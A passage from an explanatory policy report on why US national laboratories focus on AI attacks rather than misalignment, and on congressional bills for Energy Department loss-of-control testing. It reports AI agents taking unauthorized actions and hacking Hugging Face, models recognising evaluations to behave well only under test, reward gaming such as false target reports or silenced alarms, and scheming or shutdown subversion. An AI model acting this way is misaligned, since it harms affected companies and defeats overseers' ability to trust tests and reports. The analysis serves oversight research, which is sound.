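The sponsors are probably the main reason. NNSA paid 78 percent of Livermore's costs in fiscal year 2025, so Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group that follows the laboratory, exaggerates only slightly when it describes Livermore's work as "almost entirely" for NNSA. A laboratory with one dominant customer will naturally study what worries that customer. A sponsor that fears a foreign power may corrupt its satellite images or black out a city will pay for research on attacks.

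Such a sponsor has reason to care about misalignment too. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in a paper on national security (CNAS 2026) that a system that learns to optimize for the wrong objective causes problems beyond general unreliability, and that neural networks are especially hard to predict in a conflict, where there is deception and rapid change. A drone's software might learn, for instance, that it scores well by reporting targets as destroyed, whether or not they are. Sponsors' missions therefore explain why attacks get priority in the research, but they don't explain why there is no work on misalignment.

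The vocabulary of security may also play a part, because its terms tend to imply an attacker. CAISER's purpose is to harden AI systems "against adversarial threats", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and NIST's classification of attacks has the same focus. A researcher who starts by asking who the attacker is may never examine the alarm sorter with the badly chosen score.

Still, other security specialists have addressed loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows the methods intelligence analysts use to give early warning, an approach that would be familiar to people at a weapons laboratory. It ranks losses of control by severity, up to a fifth level at which corrective measures no longer work and the harm is widespread. The institute expects control to slip gradually in most cases, so it recommends watching for early indicators,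 as an analyst might watch for troop movements before an invasion.

Government researchers can study misalignment too. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions online during a safety evaluation, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

Secrecy is the remaining explanation, and nobody outside the laboratories can rule it out. Oak Ridge has restricted the results of its project on finding AI vulnerabilities at scale, and it could have done the same with a study of deception. But secrecy is less convincing here than for research on attacks, because a list of working jailbreaks helps attackers, while a general finding about how models acquire the wrong aims mostly helps developers, and companies publish such findings.

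IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, for example, describes work by a team under Pin-Yu Chen on models that learn to exploit flaws in their training environment. This can happen even if the developers have chosen the right score. Suppose the utility corrects its mistake and rewards the alarm sorter only for repaired faults, but its simulator marks a fault as repaired whenever a crew enters the substation. The sorter could then learn to send crews on pointless visits. A laboratory could publish such a result without endangering anyone, though it might understandably keep quiet about a model that already helps with weapons work.

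### Whether research on attacks also helps with misalignment

In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* calls the act "inadvertent and autonomous." No outside attacker had directed the models to do it, so a defense designed only to keep attackers out of the models would not have addressed the cause.

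Research on attacks might still have helped to find the problem beforehand, because a program can search for bad behavior whatever its cause. Photon, for example, could search for cases in which an agent acts without permission if its developers had it measure how often that happens.

*Eliciting and Analyzing Emergent Misalignment in State-of-the-Art Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program of this general kind, MisalignmentBench. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as the attacker, loads a scenario from a template and holds a multi-turn conversation with the target model, while the program checks the target's replies for misaligned behavior and records a success or failure. This is similar to what Oak Ridge already does with jailbreaks.

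A manipulated model may be misbehaving because of the manipulation. The paper's conclusion, that models need to be more robust against subtle manipulation through scenarios, is about attacks. If a model lies only after a long conversation designed to make it lie, the test has not shown that it would lie to an ordinary user. To find misalignment in the stricter sense, testers would also have to make ordinary requests. If an operator asks for a tidier screen and the alarm sorter hides a live fault, the failure cannot be attributed to an attacker.

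Defenses against attacks apply less well to misalignment than the search methods do. SelfGrader grades only the user's prompt, so it would let through a harmless request even if the agent that received it then broke into another company's network. Adversarial training would make the alarm sorter harder to fool with false readings, but it would still reward the sorter for silencing alarms.

An even more serious difficulty is that a model may behave differently when tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, summarized in *AI safety at the frontier* (2025), measures whether models can detect an evaluation and work out its purpose. A model that can do this might behave well during the test and pursue other aims afterwards.

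A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of ordinary tasks. It recognizes a fraction *a* of tests and behaves perfectly in those. If *n* independent tests reveal no misbehavior, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that

$$r < \frac{3}{n\,(1-a)}$$

If a model never recognizes a test, 60,000 clean tests put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1 in 20,000. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, the limit rises to 1 in 2,000. If it recognizes all of them, there is no limit, and a year of testing on Frontier would reveal nothing more about how the model behaves in ordinary use. The testers also don't know what share of the tests the model recognizes. Faster testing is therefore much less useful for a model that can recognize tests than for one that is merely easy to jailbreak.

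Researchers who study poisoning have faced a similar problem with hidden triggers, which ordinary tests also miss. If a model recognizes tests and misbehaves only outside them, its trigger is the absence of any sign of a test. Methods for finding hidden triggers might therefore help against misalignment, although a trigger planted by an attacker, such as the name of a particular chemical, is probably easier to find than one as general as the lack of test cues.

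The laboratories' platforms could also support research on misalignment. With Stormbreaker, a user could give an agent the same task in two settings, one with obvious signs of a simulation, such as a substation called "TEST-1", and one with realistic names and records. If the agent silenced alarms in 1 of 200 runs in the obvious simulation and 12 of 200 in the realistic one, it would probably be responding to the signs. This misalignment experiment would need few new tools. Laboratories with realistic models of the grid, or with actual equipment attached as in Colorado, would have an advantage over a company that tests its agents in a crude imitation of an office.

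### Proposals to test for loss of control

Several members of Congress want to assign work of this kind to the Energy Department by law. The most detailed proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) introduced in September 2025. The secretary of energy would have 90 days from its enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program.

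The program would cover any system whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over information such as a system's code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

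The tests would cover "adverse AI incidents", several of which are plainly misalignment. "Scheming behavior" means that a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives. A "loss-of-control scenario" can involve a system pursuing goals its designers did not intend or subverting a shutdown mechanism. The bill also requires red teams as expert as sophisticated attackers, and tests at least as demanding as the jailbreaks officials expect in the real world. Much of CAISER's existing work would therefore fit the program too.

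The bill defines loss of control very loosely, however. It includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which would cover a jailbroken chatbot, or even one that writes 300 words when its instructions allow 200. If the department counted every deviation, it could report thousands of losses of control even if none were serious. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists this bill among the laws and policies that use the term, and says policymakers have no "actionable, shared understanding" of what the term means.

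The bill would require developers to take part in the tests but would not require their models to pass, so a company could legally release a model that schemed in every test. The company would receive a formal report of the results. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would send Congress a recommendation for permanent oversight, with updates every year. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

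The bill had not become law when AGORA, a database of AI legislation, recorded its text in February 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). By mid-September its two sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections. President Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

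According to Solender, Hawley and Blumenthal argue that hacks by swarms of AI agents have removed any doubt about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The Energy Department has particular qualifications for evaluating models, because it can test them on classified subjects and its laboratories have large computers and no AI product of their own to sell to the public. Access to a model's weights would help a great deal in testing for misalignment, because testers could use techniques such as sparse autoencoders to look for aims that do not show in its conversations.

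Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, objects that the bill provides no new funding. It also argues that the bill's demands for information and its penalties amount to regulation in practice and would grow into formal regulation, even though the bill gives the department no direct power to regulate. Johnson objects that Congress should not smother American innovation with burdensome rules.

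The lack of a budget is a serious weakness, because the department would have 90 days to start testing for loss of control, with laboratories that have published little or no research on the subject. The department also leads the Genesis Mission, which depends on the rapid adoption of AI, so it might not welcome a finding that a model its scientists use is deceptive. Still, a statutory program might be the surest way to correct the shortage of research, since the laboratories work on what their sponsors ask for.

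The ATOMIC Act, a narrower bill from Representatives Celeste Maloy of Utah and Sara Jacobs of California, would have the department use the national laboratories' expertise to test advanced models for nuclear risks. Testers would check whether a model could generate sensitive nuclear information or bypass safety guardrails, and whether it behaved deceptively or unpredictably in high-stakes situations. Only developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to take part, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. The Hawley bill does not name the laboratories, though they would presumably do much of its testing.

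Congress could also pass the main idea of the Hawley bill as part of larger legislation. A long draft from Senator Blackburn's office includes an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and a section on developers' obligation to participate, under nearly the same headings as the Hawley bill.

Other proposals would give most of the authority to different departments. The draft Great American AI Act would make the Commerce Department's AI center permanent in law and authorize $100 million a year for it, ten times its current budget. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the Energy Department would share a new testbed program with NIST and the National Science Foundation. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions, and send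 government auditors to test their products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the measure is unlikely to become law, partly because Trump has suggested he would not sign it.

*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face hack, members of the House introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. According to Law360, the Department of Homeland Security would give the order. If Commerce or Homeland Security ends up in charge, the energy laboratories would probably play the same role as in TRAINS, supplying experts and computers for tests that another agency designs. Whether they study misalignment would then depend largely on whether that agency asks them to.
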